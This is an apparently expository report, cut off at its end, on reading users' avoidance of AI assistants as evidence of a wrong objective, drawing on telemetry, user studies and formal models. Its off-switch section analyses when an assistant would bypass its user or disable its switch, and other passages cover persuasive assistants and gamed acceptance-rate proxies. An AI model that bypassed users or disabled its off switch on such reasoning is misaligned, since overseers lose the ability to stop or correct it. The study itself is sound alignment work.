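# User Workarounds and Avoidance as Evidence of Misalignment in Deployed Assistants

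## The behaviours and the question they raise

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, drafts text, writes code or gives advice, sometimes without being asked. Companies have built such assistants into search engines, browsers, word processors and hospital software. People who dislike what an assistant does can complain, but many instead close the session, work around the feature, switch it off or ignore its output. *Avoidance* is the umbrella term for these four reactions. It interests AI alignment researchers because it might be a sign of a *wrong objective*, meaning that the system reliably aims at something other than what its users want or need. However, it might also be due only to a clumsy interface or a user in a hurry.

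Suppose a woman writes funding applications in a word processor with a built-in assistant. Whenever she pauses, the assistant suggests her next sentence in grey type. At first she accepts many of the suggestions and rewrites them. A few weeks later she ignores them, and after a month she turns the feature off. She has never rated a suggestion or written to the company, so its engineers have only her behaviour as evidence, and at least five explanations fit it.

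Users may reject an assistant's suggestions because it has the wrong objective. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such an assistant for *Reactive Writers*, prompting a GPT-3-based model to push either a favourable or a critical view of social media regardless of what the writer thought. They then interviewed 19 people who had just written with it. One participant who disagreed with the assistant's stance found the suggestions annoying and wanted to replace them with their own text. But an assistant can also have the right objective and pursue it badly. When students in *Think Before You Accept* (2026) rejected suggestions for a piece of academic writing, their reasons included factual errors, logical flaws and theories irrelevant to the argument.

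The problem may instead be how and when the text appears. A sentence that pops up at the cursor forces the writer to read when she meant to think, and she may dismiss it unread. In pilot studies for *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), rejections within 0.3 seconds were consistently too quick to reflect a judgement of the content. Privacy is a fourth possible explanation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, points out in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that people may not want their work used to train AI, whether or not they find the features useful.

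Finally, her needs may have changed because she has finished drafting, knows what she wants to say, and has no use for more sentences. Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, gave 16 people an assistant that offered unprompted suggestions for a week. The writers ignored 641 of its 1,100 suggestions (58%), yet rated their satisfaction at 8.16 out of 10 on average. They told interviewers that they kept typing when they already knew what came next. The sample was small and favourably disposed, since the writers had configured the assistant themselves, so the rating is weak evidence about commercial products. But the study does show that people can ignore most of an assistant's suggestions and still be highly satisfied with it.

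### Four kinds of avoidance and the traces they leave

Rewriting a suggestion and typing past it are forms of *quiet non-compliance*, which means ignoring, overriding or redoing the system's output without telling it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a packing list and then packs from memory does the same. Coding tools keep some of the fullest records of this behaviour. According to *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry*, part of the documentation for Microsoft's code editor VS Code, the Copilot Chat assistant can export each decision to accept or reject an edit, each use of "copy" or "insert", and a survival score between 0 and 1 for how much of the AI-written code remains after later changes. Customers have to turn this export on, and by default it leaves out prompts and replies, which might explain a low survival score.

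A product does not record edits made outside it. If the applicant copies a paragraph into her email program and rewrites it there, the word processor's log ends at the copying, which looks like approval. Some copying isn't counted either. GitHub, which runs the Copilot coding assistant, counts a click on the Copy button as an acceptance but does not count the keyboard shortcut Ctrl+C, so its acceptance figure can include code that the programmer threw away and miss code that the programmer kept.

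*To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) examined how students handled code suggestions and found 71 cases where they typed out a suggestion by hand. In 53 of these, they changed the code immediately afterwards. A tool that counted only presses of the accept key would miss both the use of the suggestion and the change.

*Disabling* means switching off a feature or the whole assistant. Mozilla's browser Firefox has offered a single page for this since version 148, which began rolling out on 24 February 2026 (FlowingData, *Firefox will provide option to turn off AI features*, 2026). In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (2026), Mozilla's chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo, reports that in the following months about 1% of users turned off AI completely and 3% turned off particular features. Enzor-DeMeo also warns against concluding that the other users love AI. Disabling is an unusually clear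 event, but the developer doesn't learn the reason for it and receives no further reactions to that feature from that user. The reasons can be benign. Writers in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) wanted an off switch to protect their concentration, and one wanted to silence particular functions while deliberately breaking grammar rules.

To use a *workaround* is to reach one's goal in a way the designers did not intend while still nominally using the system. Some people who dislike the AI summaries above Google's search results add a swear word to their query. Government Technology reports that when the technology site Ars Technica tested this, no summary appeared for queries containing a swear word, but milder adjectives such as "lousy" did not prevent one. In the *Reactive Writers* interviews, a trained writer described typing so fast that the assistant had no pause in which to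 make a suggestion. Google's log of the first workaround would show a rude search. A log of the second would show a burst of fluent typing and a drop in the number of suggestions shown, which an engineer could easily mistake for a sign that the writing was going well.

Whether people who dislike an AI feature work around it or disable it depends partly on what ways of turning it off the product offers. Windows Central's *Microsoft admits people don't want AI in search* reports that in November 2026 Microsoft gave Bing users a browser extension with an off switch and an official tag, "-ai", that removes AI features from a single search. A Bing user who types the tag wants the same thing as the swearing Google user. Microsoft can count uses of the tag, while Google would have to guess which users swear for that reason, so a difference between the two companies' figures for disabling would reflect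 the options they offer more than what their users want.

The remaining kind is *disengagement*, which means ending a session early, using the assistant less, or leaving it for good. For example, a man might ask a chatbot twice about a tax form, then close the tab and ring his sister. Professionals also disengage. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research by Lebovitz and colleagues on radiologists who dropped the AI's input because reconciling it with their own judgement took too much effort. The paper advises organisations that falling use among experienced people may mean the system gives advice too often, which is a different fault from giving advice that serves the wrong goal.

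Disengagement leaves the least evidence of the four behaviours, because the user just stops writing, and satisfied users do that too. Occasionally the user's last message, such as a complaint, helps to tell the two apart. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sampled 2,000 complaints that users had typed into their chats with a large Chinese AI assistant. Over 83% of these conversations ended right after the assistant made a poor attempt to fix the problem.

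Usage counts also have gaps. Network settings can block the data that a programmer's editor sends to GitHub, in which case GitHub can tell that the programmer is active but not what they did. GitHub also classifies some people as "passive users", who may consult Copilot regularly without applying any of its edits. Someone who reads Copilot's answers and writes the code by hand can therefore look much like someone who has almost stopped using Copilot.

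### Wrong objective or poor ability

Of the five explanations for the applicant's behaviour, the two that people most often confuse are a wrong objective and incompetence. To separate them, it helps to ask whether the behaviour would disappear if the system were more able but had the same aim. If it would, the fault lies in ability, and a stronger model may fix it. If the behaviour would persist, a stronger model will pursue the same unwanted end more skilfully.

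The assistant in *Reactive Writers* aimed to promote one view of social media. A more capable model with the same aim would promote that view in better prose, but a participant who disagreed would have just as much reason to delete it. If a suggestion contained a false reference, however, a more capable system with the same aim would get the reference right.

However, the behaviour has to go away because users now get what they want. A more persuasive assistant could also stop people from deleting its suggestions by changing their minds, and Bhat and colleagues saw some of this even with an old model. One participant recalled that a suggestion had more or less convinced them that the drawbacks of social media were greater. Participants also described pressing the accept key before they had read the whole sentence. All 19 had written with an assistant designed to promote one view, yet only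 three found it mainly intrusive, and just one of those three objected chiefly to its opinions. The other two disliked its style or found it unoriginal. Some participants happened to share the stance they were assigned, which partly explains why so few objected. Still, the experimenters had deliberately given the assistant a wrong objective, and very little of the avoidance pointed to it.

The test is harder to apply in other cases. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment with 118 Indian and American writers. Inline suggestions gave the Americans larger productivity gains and pulled the Indians' writing towards Western style. Suppose one of the Indian writers keeps rewriting such suggestions. If the system's aim is to predict what she would say next, it is failing at a good aim, and a more able version would adapt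 to the cues in her text. If its aim is to produce the continuation that was most common in its training data, greater ability would not help, because that continuation may well still be a Western one. The two systems look the same to her. Applying the test therefore requires knowing what the system is aiming at, which is often in dispute for a trained language model.

Many studies use "misalignment" more loosely, for any visible breakdown between user and assistant. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts a breakdown when the developer corrects the agent or objects in the conversation. Even an unintentional bug counts if the developer points it out, but not if the developer fixes it without comment. Such a visible objection is *pushback*, which differs from avoidance because the user has told the system that something is wrong.

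### Feedback that users give and feedback that developers infer

*Explicit feedback* is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as a star rating or a thumbs-down. *Implicit feedback* is behaviour that a developer reads as a judgement although nobody asked the user for one. *Feedback by Design* (2026) lists clicks, skips and the time a person spends on an item as examples of implicit feedback. Researchers classify corrections differently. *Feedback by Design* counts them as explicit, whereas Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, treat a correction typed mid-chat as implicit and collect such reactions from conversation logs instead of asking users for a verdict. This report follows the second usage because it is more convenient for studying avoidance.

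Developers want implicit feedback because it is plentiful and requires no extra effort from users. Liu and colleagues note that asking people directly can disrupt what they are doing. People also have little reason to answer, because clicking "dislike" does not finish the task or improve the reply already on the screen. In 40,000 sessions, Hong and colleagues found 10,337 cases of users repeating a request and 4,773 of users rephrasing one, but only 65 clicks on the dislike button, a ratio of more than 230 to 1.

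These behaviours are ambiguous, since a person may repeat a request because the answer was bad or because she would like another one like it. Hong and colleagues also look for "skimming", when a user moves on without really reading the reply. Their rule flags a follow-up message that comes within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the reply. For a reply of 800 characters, roughly the average in their test set, the second condition allows two minutes, so only the 30-second limit matters. A fast reader who found the one fact she needed would also be flagged. The researchers calibrated the thresholds on cases that came before an explicit dislike and had a language model check the matches, which should remove some, but not all, of these errors.

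### Looking for faults and training on reactions

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the developer does next. It matters little if the developer uses avoidance only to decide where to look for faults. If many users rewrite the assistant's closing paragraphs, an engineer reads some of those paragraphs to work out what is wrong with them, and if the real cause turns out to be a slow connection, the engineer has lost an afternoon. The ambiguity matters more if the developer uses avoidance as a *training target*, adjusting the system automatically to make the reaction rarer, because nobody then has to find out why it occurred. The reaction has become a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing the developer cares about, and any change that makes it rarer counts as a success.

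The acceptance rate of a coding assistant, a proxy for the quality of its suggestions, can rise sharply without the suggestions getting better. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a small filter that used typing speed, file navigation and editing activity to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion from a language model. When acceptance was unlikely, the filter did not call the model. Over four months of ordinary use, the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%. Programmers presumably welcomed having fewer interruptions, but the filter never saw the code or the prompt, so it cannot have improved the wording of any suggestion. GitHub tells its customers that a high acceptance rate indicates relevant and useful suggestions, though it also advises them not to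 rely on any single number. A manager who read the 34.2% that way would wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

The same data can be used both to find an assistant's faults and to train it. Hong and colleagues turned conversations that users had marked with a dislike into test questions. They also trained a model to predict whether a user would react well or badly to a reply. It was right 77.2% of the time, against 75.3% for the best of 26 general-purpose models, and they present it as a step towards optimising assistants. Once a developer trains an assistant to score well with that predictor, users' clicks become a training target. Liu and colleagues give a reason to hesitate. Some of the praise in their chat logs came from users whose improper requests the model had not refused, and a system trained to earn more praise would also learn from those cases.

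One precaution is to discard reactions that are hard to interpret. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a system that learns from its users during deployment. A language model first decides whether a reaction is a clear verdict, and it is instructed to treat silence and moving on without comment as unclear. This keeps much guesswork out of training, but it would also exclude the case of the woman with the funding applications, who said nothing about the assistant before she turned it off.

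## What formal models say avoidance can reveal

The woman who turned off her writing assistant gave no reason, but she could have left it on, so she presumably preferred writing without suggestions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) expresses this kind of reasoning mathematically for robots that learn what people want from what they do. Its framework treats an instruction, a correction and the press of an off switch as the same sort of evidence. One can use it to work out how much a developer could learn from avoidance, and how much the developer would have to know beforehand.

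### Reading a choice as evidence

The designer of such a robot starts with the *option set*, which is everything the person could have done at that moment. Someone standing next to a robot with an off switch can press it or do nothing. The designer then needs a *grounding function*, which translates each option into the robot behaviour that follows from it, because people care about what the robot does, not about the switch. The robot carries on with its plan if the person does nothing and stops where it is if the person presses the switch. For the woman with the funding applications, the options translate into a document with suggestions to the end and one in which they stop on page three.

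A *reward function*, r, gives each of these courses of events a number for how good it is by the person's own standards. The robot does not know r and has to infer it, which requires an assumption about how reliably people pick the better option. Jeon and colleagues use the Boltzmann rule, a common model of choice in psychology and economics. If ψ(c) is the behaviour that option c leads to, the probability that the person chooses c is

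P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The number β measures reliability. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person picks the best option almost every time. For an off switch, with r_off and r_on as the rewards of stopping and continuing, the rule becomes

P(off | r) = exp(β · r_off) / (exp(β · r_off) + exp(β · r_on))

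The robot then updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule. It multiplies its prior probability for each candidate reward function by the probability of the observed choice under that function, then rescales the results to sum to one.

Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann rule from the idea that people settle for options that are good enough. If all we know is that someone's choices fall short of the best by a certain amount on average, the rule gives the distribution that fits this fact without further assumptions. A larger shortfall means a smaller β. The derivation justifies the rule for someone whose mistakes have no pattern, but not for someone who always overlooks the same menu.

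Other kinds of avoidance fit the framework too. When a writer rewrites a suggestion, the option set contains the original sentence and the new one, and the rewrite is evidence that the writer prefers the new one. Jeon and colleagues also include traces that people leave without thinking of the robot. If a carpet on the shortest path through a room has no footprints, people have probably been walking around it for a reason. Assistant-written code that is gone from the file a week later is a similar trace. Workarounds are harder to fit in because the designer has to list the options in advance, and a workaround is by definition a route the designer did not intend.

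### A worked example

Suppose a developer considers only two possibilities. The assistant is either bad for this user, so continuing to use it is worth −2 to her, or good for her, so continuing is worth +1. Switching it off is worth 0, β is 1, and the developer's prior probability that the assistant is bad is 0.1.

If the assistant is bad, she switches it off with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. If it is good, she does so with probability 1 / (1 + exp(1)), or 0.27. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another, in this case 0.88 / 0.27, or about 3.3. The prior odds of a bad assistant were 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 3.3 gives odds of about 0.36, which is a probability of about 0.27 that the assistant is bad. It is still probably good even though she switched it off, because good assistants were much more common to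 begin with and more than a quarter of their users switch them off anyway.

Now suppose switching off is worth −2 to her, perhaps because the setting is hard to find or because turning off the suggestions also turns off a spellchecker she likes. Putting up with a bad assistant is also worth −2, so she switches a bad one off half the time, compared with only about 5% of the time for a good one.

| | Switching off is free | Switching off costs 2 |
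|---|---|---|
| Probability of switching off a bad assistant | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Probability of switching off a good assistant | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio after switching off | 3.3 | 10.5 |
| Probability that the assistant is bad after switching off | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Likelihood ratio after leaving it on | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Probability that the assistant is bad after leaving it on | 0.02 | 0.06 |

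The same act now raises the probability that the assistant is bad to 0.54, because people rarely go to such trouble to avoid something that suits them. Keeping the assistant on becomes weaker evidence that it is good, since its ratio of 0.53 is much closer to 1, the value at which an observation carries no information. When a product is hard to leave, departures are therefore rarer but more informative, and the many users who stay reveal less. But however hard it is to leave, the ratio for a departure in this example stays below exp(3), about 20, so one departure cannot raise the probability of a bad assistant above 0.69.

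Switching off is weaker evidence of a bad assistant if she also gains something from it unrelated to the quality of the suggestions. If she values keeping her drafts private at +2, she switches off a bad assistant with probability 0.98 and a good one with probability 0.73. The ratio of these probabilities falls to 1.3, and the final probability that the assistant is bad falls to 0.13, barely above where it started.

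All these payoffs are invented. The calculation also assumes that the user can foresee what continuing would be like, and that the developer knows her payoffs, her β and how much payoff she loses by switching off. When she loses nothing by switching off, the ratio is 3.3. It would drop to 1.3 if β were 0.2, so that she chose nearly at random, and rise to 21 if β were 3.

The penalty for switching off is the most troublesome of these, because the formula uses only the difference between the rewards for staying and for switching off. A good assistant with a reward of +1 and no penalty for switching off has a difference of +1 in favour of staying. So does a bad assistant with a reward of −2 and a penalty of 3. In both cases 27% of users switch off, so a developer couldn't tell the two products apart even after watching a million users. The developer needs to measure the penalty separately.

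More data can mislead when the observations are not independent. Jeon and colleagues combine several observations by multiplying their likelihoods, which is correct if the observations are independent once r is fixed. Three independent decisions to switch off would raise the probability of a bad assistant from 0.1 to about 0.80. But if one user switches off the assistant on her laptop, phone and office computer because of a single newspaper article about privacy, she has made one decision, and counting it as three overstates the evidence.

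A "bad" assistant in this example does not necessarily have a wrong objective. An assistant that pushes an unwanted opinion and one that tries to help but keeps making mistakes could both be worth −2 to the user. If the developer thought the two were equally likely before the user switched off the assistant, they are still equally likely afterward, however inconvenient switching off is. To tell them apart, the developer needs an observation that is more probable under one than the other, such as what users do after the assistant becomes more capable.

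One such observation might be how people object. A chatbot user who dislikes an answer can close the window or type a correction. Jeon and colleagues point out that the choice between types of feedback, which they call the *meta-choice*, is itself informative. They tested this in a simulated grid where a robot has to reach a goal without crossing lava, and a simulated person could correct the robot's path or turn it off. In one layout, every available correction still led through lava, so turning the robot off was the sensible choice. A robot that took account of the rejected corrections became more confident that lava was bad. By analogy, a user who leaves without objecting may have concluded that no correction would help, as one would expect if the assistant had the wrong objective.

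I would not lean on this reading without evidence that users weigh the two options at all.

When the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random but the robot assumed the choice was deliberate, the robot formed badly mistaken beliefs and performed worse. Jeon and colleagues also note that people may avoid a type of feedback because it takes effort. For example, typing out what is wrong with a paragraph takes more effort than closing a tab.

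### When the developer guesses the options wrongly

Everything so far assumes the developer knows what the user could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when that assumption is false. In its opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she has not noticed the cheaper, larger packet on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

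The researchers measured the damage in four simulated grids with lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in her option set, and the robot interpreted that route using a different set. The loss was the gap between the robot's performance and what it would have achieved had it known her real options. The mistake often made no difference, and the median loss was zero in every class of mistake they tested. In the most harmful class, the person's set lacked the best route, and each set contained routes that the other lacked. The mean loss there was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the person's set lacked the best route but the robot's set included all of her options. The largest single loss was 24.7.

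The large losses come from cases where the robot learns the opposite of the truth. In one illustration, a person has only two routes to choose from, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumes she was choosing between that route and several shorter ones with less lava. Because she appears to have picked the worst option, the robot infers that she prefers long routes with more lava.

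Workarounds can mislead a system that learns from queries. Some Google users add swear words to their searches to avoid AI summaries. If the system is designed on the assumption that people choose their words only to describe what they are looking for, it will infer that these users are interested in profanity.

A hidden off switch can also make a bad assistant look good. In the example where switching off is free, suppose that 80% of users don't know the switch exists. If the assistant is bad, 88% of those who do know switch it off, which is about 18% of all users. A developer who thinks everyone knows about the switch expects 27% of users to switch off a good assistant and 88% to switch off a bad one, and so concludes from the 18% that the assistant is good. A user switching off is still 3.3 times as likely with a bad assistant as with a good one, because only users who know about the switch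 can use it. But the same ratio for a user leaving the assistant on rises from 0.16 to 0.87, so leaving it on is now only weak evidence that the assistant is good.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers lean towards assuming a large option set, since this makes the most harmful class of mistake less likely. That seems sensible for workarounds, where the developer may not have thought of what the user was really doing. It is poor advice for the hidden switch, where the developer has assumed an option that most users lack. One of their own experiments also shows that assuming an extra option can do harm. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot's set included one more route, which avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and this led to a loss of 0.67. They also drew most of their option sets at random, so we can learn little from their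 averages about how often real developers make each mistake.

### When a system has reason to leave the switch alone

Avoidance can be evidence only if people are able to avoid the system. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that pursues its user's interests would let the user turn it off. The machine has a plan whose value to the user, U, may be positive or negative, and only the user knows U. The machine can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the user, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or announce the plan and wait for the user to let it proceed or turn it off.

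If the user is perfectly rational, she stops the plan exactly when it would harm her. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. With the numbers from the worked example, acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2), or 0.7. Waiting has an expected value of 0.9, because the user lets the good plans through and blocks the bad ones. The difference of 0.2 is the value of the information in her decision.

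This reason to wait disappears if the machine is certain about U. A rational user would only do what the machine expects, so asking her gains nothing. If she might make a mistake, asking her does harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool. The car knows where it should go and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so putting an off switch within the toddler's reach would be irresponsible.

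Even an assistant that is uncertain whether its plan is good can sometimes do better by bypassing the user than by waiting for her decision. In the worked example with β = 1, the user turns off a good assistant 27% of the time. Waiting is worth 0.63, less than the 0.7 from bypassing her, because her mistaken refusals reduce the expected value by 0.24 while her justified ones prevent an expected loss of 0.18. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis from the original paper's bell-shaped beliefs and particular kind of user error to any belief and any pattern of error. Whether waiting is better still depends on how likely the plan is to be good, how much is at stake each way, and how often the user judges correctly.

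The machine's choice also depends on what earlier users did. If it sees a user switch it off and updates its probability of being bad to 0.27, bypassing the next user with the same needs is worth 0.20 and waiting is worth 0.47, so it has a reason to wait. If the first user leaves it on, the probability falls to 0.02, and bypassing the next user is worth 0.95 while waiting is worth 0.71. Seeing a user leave it on therefore makes the machine more confident and reduces its reason to keep the switch available. This would be a serious problem if people had kept using the machine only because quitting was difficult or the switch was hard to find.

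Later work found similar weaknesses. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, a robot estimates the user's preferences from a signal.

This 2025 paper proves that the robot never disables its switch if the user is fully rational. If the user's rationality has limits, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a LessWrong post about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (the framework behind the off-switch game), discusses what happens when that uncertainty runs out. A machine that has learned everything it can may be certain and still be wrong. If it is convinced that the user loves vanilla ice cream, it can explain away her request for chocolate as a bias against admitting her plain tastes. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that a machine might not value learning, and that even one that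 does might not learn what people actually prefer.

The original game also assumes that the user knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an assistant can have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational user. In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The user's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The code works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. Code for version 1.0 is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Code for version 2.0 is worth +5 on version 2.0 but −5 on version 1.0, because it crashes the computer.

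If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, since running unknown code is worth −1 to her on average, and a user with version 2.0 should agree. The expected value is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the old-version code without asking and asks only about the new-version code.

The example also shows how little a rational refusal may reveal. When the assistant always asks, users with version 1.0 reject helpful code and code that would crash their computers at the same rate. A developer who counted refusals would learn which operating system people have, but nothing about the quality of the code. Giving one side more information does not reliably help, either. Garber and colleagues prove that when the user is better informed, it can be optimal for the machine to defer less.

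They also point out that the original result holds only if giving feedback doesn't reduce the user's utility, as Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022. In the example with the rational user, waiting gained 0.2, so an interruption that reduced her utility by more than 0.2 would outweigh the benefit of asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves mention another limit, which is that the user's decision is the machine's only source of information in their game. If the machine could learn about U elsewhere, it might have reason to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

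Today's assistants do not explicitly calculate these values before each reply, so the theorems don't predict what they will do, but the reasoning does apply to the people who design them. If a product team is confident in its assistant and believes that users who switch it off are mostly mistaken, the team has the same reason as the machine in the game to put the switch somewhere inconvenient. Doing so loses the evidence that could have shown the team it was wrong.

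### Long sessions and abrupt quitting

The Boltzmann rule allows for random mistakes, but people also do things they consistently regret. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to finishing a bowl of crisps at a party. A host who refills the bowl because it is empty may make things worse for a guest who wanted to stop. In their model of platforms that show a stream of items, such as posts or videos, each user has an impulsive self (system 1) and a reflective self (system 2). They treat the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants.

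The model has three parameters. The first is the ratio v̄/W, where v̄ is the average value of an item and W is the value of whatever else the user could do in that time. The *span*, q, is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. The *moreishness*, p, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

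A session therefore has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs her W, the value of what she could have been doing instead. The expected length of a session is

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and its expected value to the user is

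S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the platform, and it can foresee the impulsive phase. The user takes part only if S is not negative. Otherwise she stays away, and the length and value of her sessions are zero.

Let v̄ = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, and increase the moreishness step by step:

| Moreishness p | Items per session | Value of a session to the user |
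|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.81 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

A company that tracked only session length would see sessions triple while their value to the user fell to zero. One more small change in the same direction would make the user quit altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the setting that maximises engagement always gives the user zero value. They call the sudden departure going "cold turkey", and in their model the most engaged users can be the ones closest to quitting.

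Longer sessions can also be a good sign. With no moreishness and a span of 0.8, the average session has five items and is worth 10 to the user, while the five-item session in the table was worth 1. The company cannot tell from session length which of these products it has.

People usually come to an assistant with a task, so the impulsive self may matter less than it does for a video feed. But in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, engagement can rise while value falls even without an impulsive self. This can happen when content holds people for longer but gives them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If v̄ falls from 3 to 1.5 while q rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and p is zero throughout, sessions grow from 2 items to 5 and their value drops from 4 to 2.5. A chatbot that spreads an answer over five exchanges would produce the same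 pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement is a reasonable guide to value when nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

The model also changes how to interpret disengagement. A user who ends a session has often just had enough, while one who stays away for good has judged that S is negative. S can become negative for several reasons. With p = 0.75 in the table, the user quits as soon as W rises above 1.2, and a better competitor or a new hobby could raise W that far without any change in the product.

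Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways to tell whether people keep using a product because they value it or because they find it hard to stop. If sessions get longer while fewer people use the product at all, it is probably becoming harder to stop using and less valuable. A company can also suggest a break mid-session and see how many people leave, since a break gives them a chance to reflect on whether to continue. It can also survey people after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop consuming.

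These tests and the model both assume that users correctly predict how much they will get out of a session. People who misjudge this may keep coming back even when sessions leave them worse off, and experiments have examined this possibility directly. The model also treats the items as independent draws from a fixed pool and leaves out habits that build up over months.

### When dissatisfied users leave the data

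Users who leave no longer count in a company's averages, a loss called *attrition*. The worked example illustrates this if the 0.1 is read as a share of users instead of a probability, so that the assistant serves one user in ten badly. If switching off takes no effort, 88% of the badly served users leave, and so do 27% of the others. Badly served users make up about 2% of those who remain. A survey of current users would therefore show a much more contented group, even though the assistant has not changed.

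Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled what happens when a company goes on to retrain its system on the users who stay. Users belong to groups, such as speakers of different dialects, and the company may not know who belongs to which. In each round, a group keeps a fraction of its members that depends on how well the system serves them, and some newcomers arrive:

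λ(t + 1) = λ(t) · ν(R(t)) + b

Here λ is the expected number of users in the group, R is the group's average loss (for instance, its error rate), ν is the fraction who stay at that level of loss, and b is the number of newcomers. The company then trains the next version to minimise the average loss over the remaining users.

To see how this affects the average error, suppose two groups start with 1,000 users each and gain 1,000 newcomers per round. The system makes errors 10% of the time for one group and 40% for the other, and the fraction of each group that leaves each round equals its error rate. The average error starts at 25%. If the system never changes, the groups settle at 10,000 and 2,500 users, and the average error falls to 16%. If the company then retrains on this population, and the error rates become 5% for the large group and 50% for the small one, the groups settle at 20,000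 and 2,000 users and the average falls to about 9%. The company's main measure of quality has improved, even though service has become worse for the group it already served worst.

An imbalance can develop even between groups that start out equal. In one example from Hashimoto and colleagues, the system has to pick a single number, half the users want −1 and the other half want +1, and the loss R is the squared distance from what the user wants. Choosing 0 treats both groups alike, but if the fraction of users who stay is exp(−R), this balance is unstable. If 51% of users want −1, the choice with the lowest average loss moves to −0.02. The larger group then keeps 38.3% of its users and the smaller group 35.3%, so the imbalance grows and the next choice moves further toward −1. In a simulation with two equally large groups that the system at first served about equally well, random fluctuations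 were enough to start this process, and after 500 rounds almost no data came from one of the groups.

The evidence from real people is more limited. Hashimoto and colleagues had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers retype tweets with an autocomplete system, some in African-American English and some in Standard American English. They collected 1,000 responses across ten versions of the system, asking each time how satisfied the worker was and whether they would keep using it. The researchers estimated retention from these answers and simulated the later rounds, so no one actually left. They also assigned the dialects to workers instead of recruiting people who spoke them.

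They also tested a remedy, *distributionally robust optimisation*, which trains the system to do well on the worst-served part of its data by giving extra weight to examples with high loss. It needs no information about who belongs to which group. For the African-American English tweets, it raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and estimated retention from 0.70 to 0.85, while serving the other group slightly worse. The method can protect a group only while some of its members are still in the data, and it can give extra weight to noise or deliberate sabotage as if it came from a poorly served group.

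With the robust system, people retyping the African-American English tweets were more satisfied than those retyping the Standard American English ones. Their comments suggested that they cared more about whether the system could complete slang than whether it could complete common words, a preference the training loss did not reflect. Part of the dissatisfaction with autocomplete may therefore have come from a wrong objective rather than poor ability, and the retention figures alone would not have revealed this.

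## Field studies of workarounds, overrides and disabled features

Logs and retention figures record that people avoided a system, but rarely why. Researchers who watch users in person can see what happened just before they avoided it and ask them about it afterwards. Researchers have used this method, or a similar one, to study barcode scanners and drug alerts in hospitals, packing software in warehouses and warning systems in cars. These systems are simpler than a language model and easier to judge, because there is less dispute about what each one is meant to do.

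*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) offers a way to sort the causes. It describes a process in which several factors determine whether people consider a workaround and how they carry it out. Some causes, such as an instruction that would harm a patient, give people a reason to depart from the procedure and may reveal a fault in the system. Other causes, such as an off switch within reach, only make the departure easy. They affect how often people act on their reasons, but they are poor evidence about the system's quality. Alter also uses the theory to study how workarounds sometimes lead to larger planned changes in a system, and one of the warehouse studies describes such a change.

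### Nurses and barcode scanners

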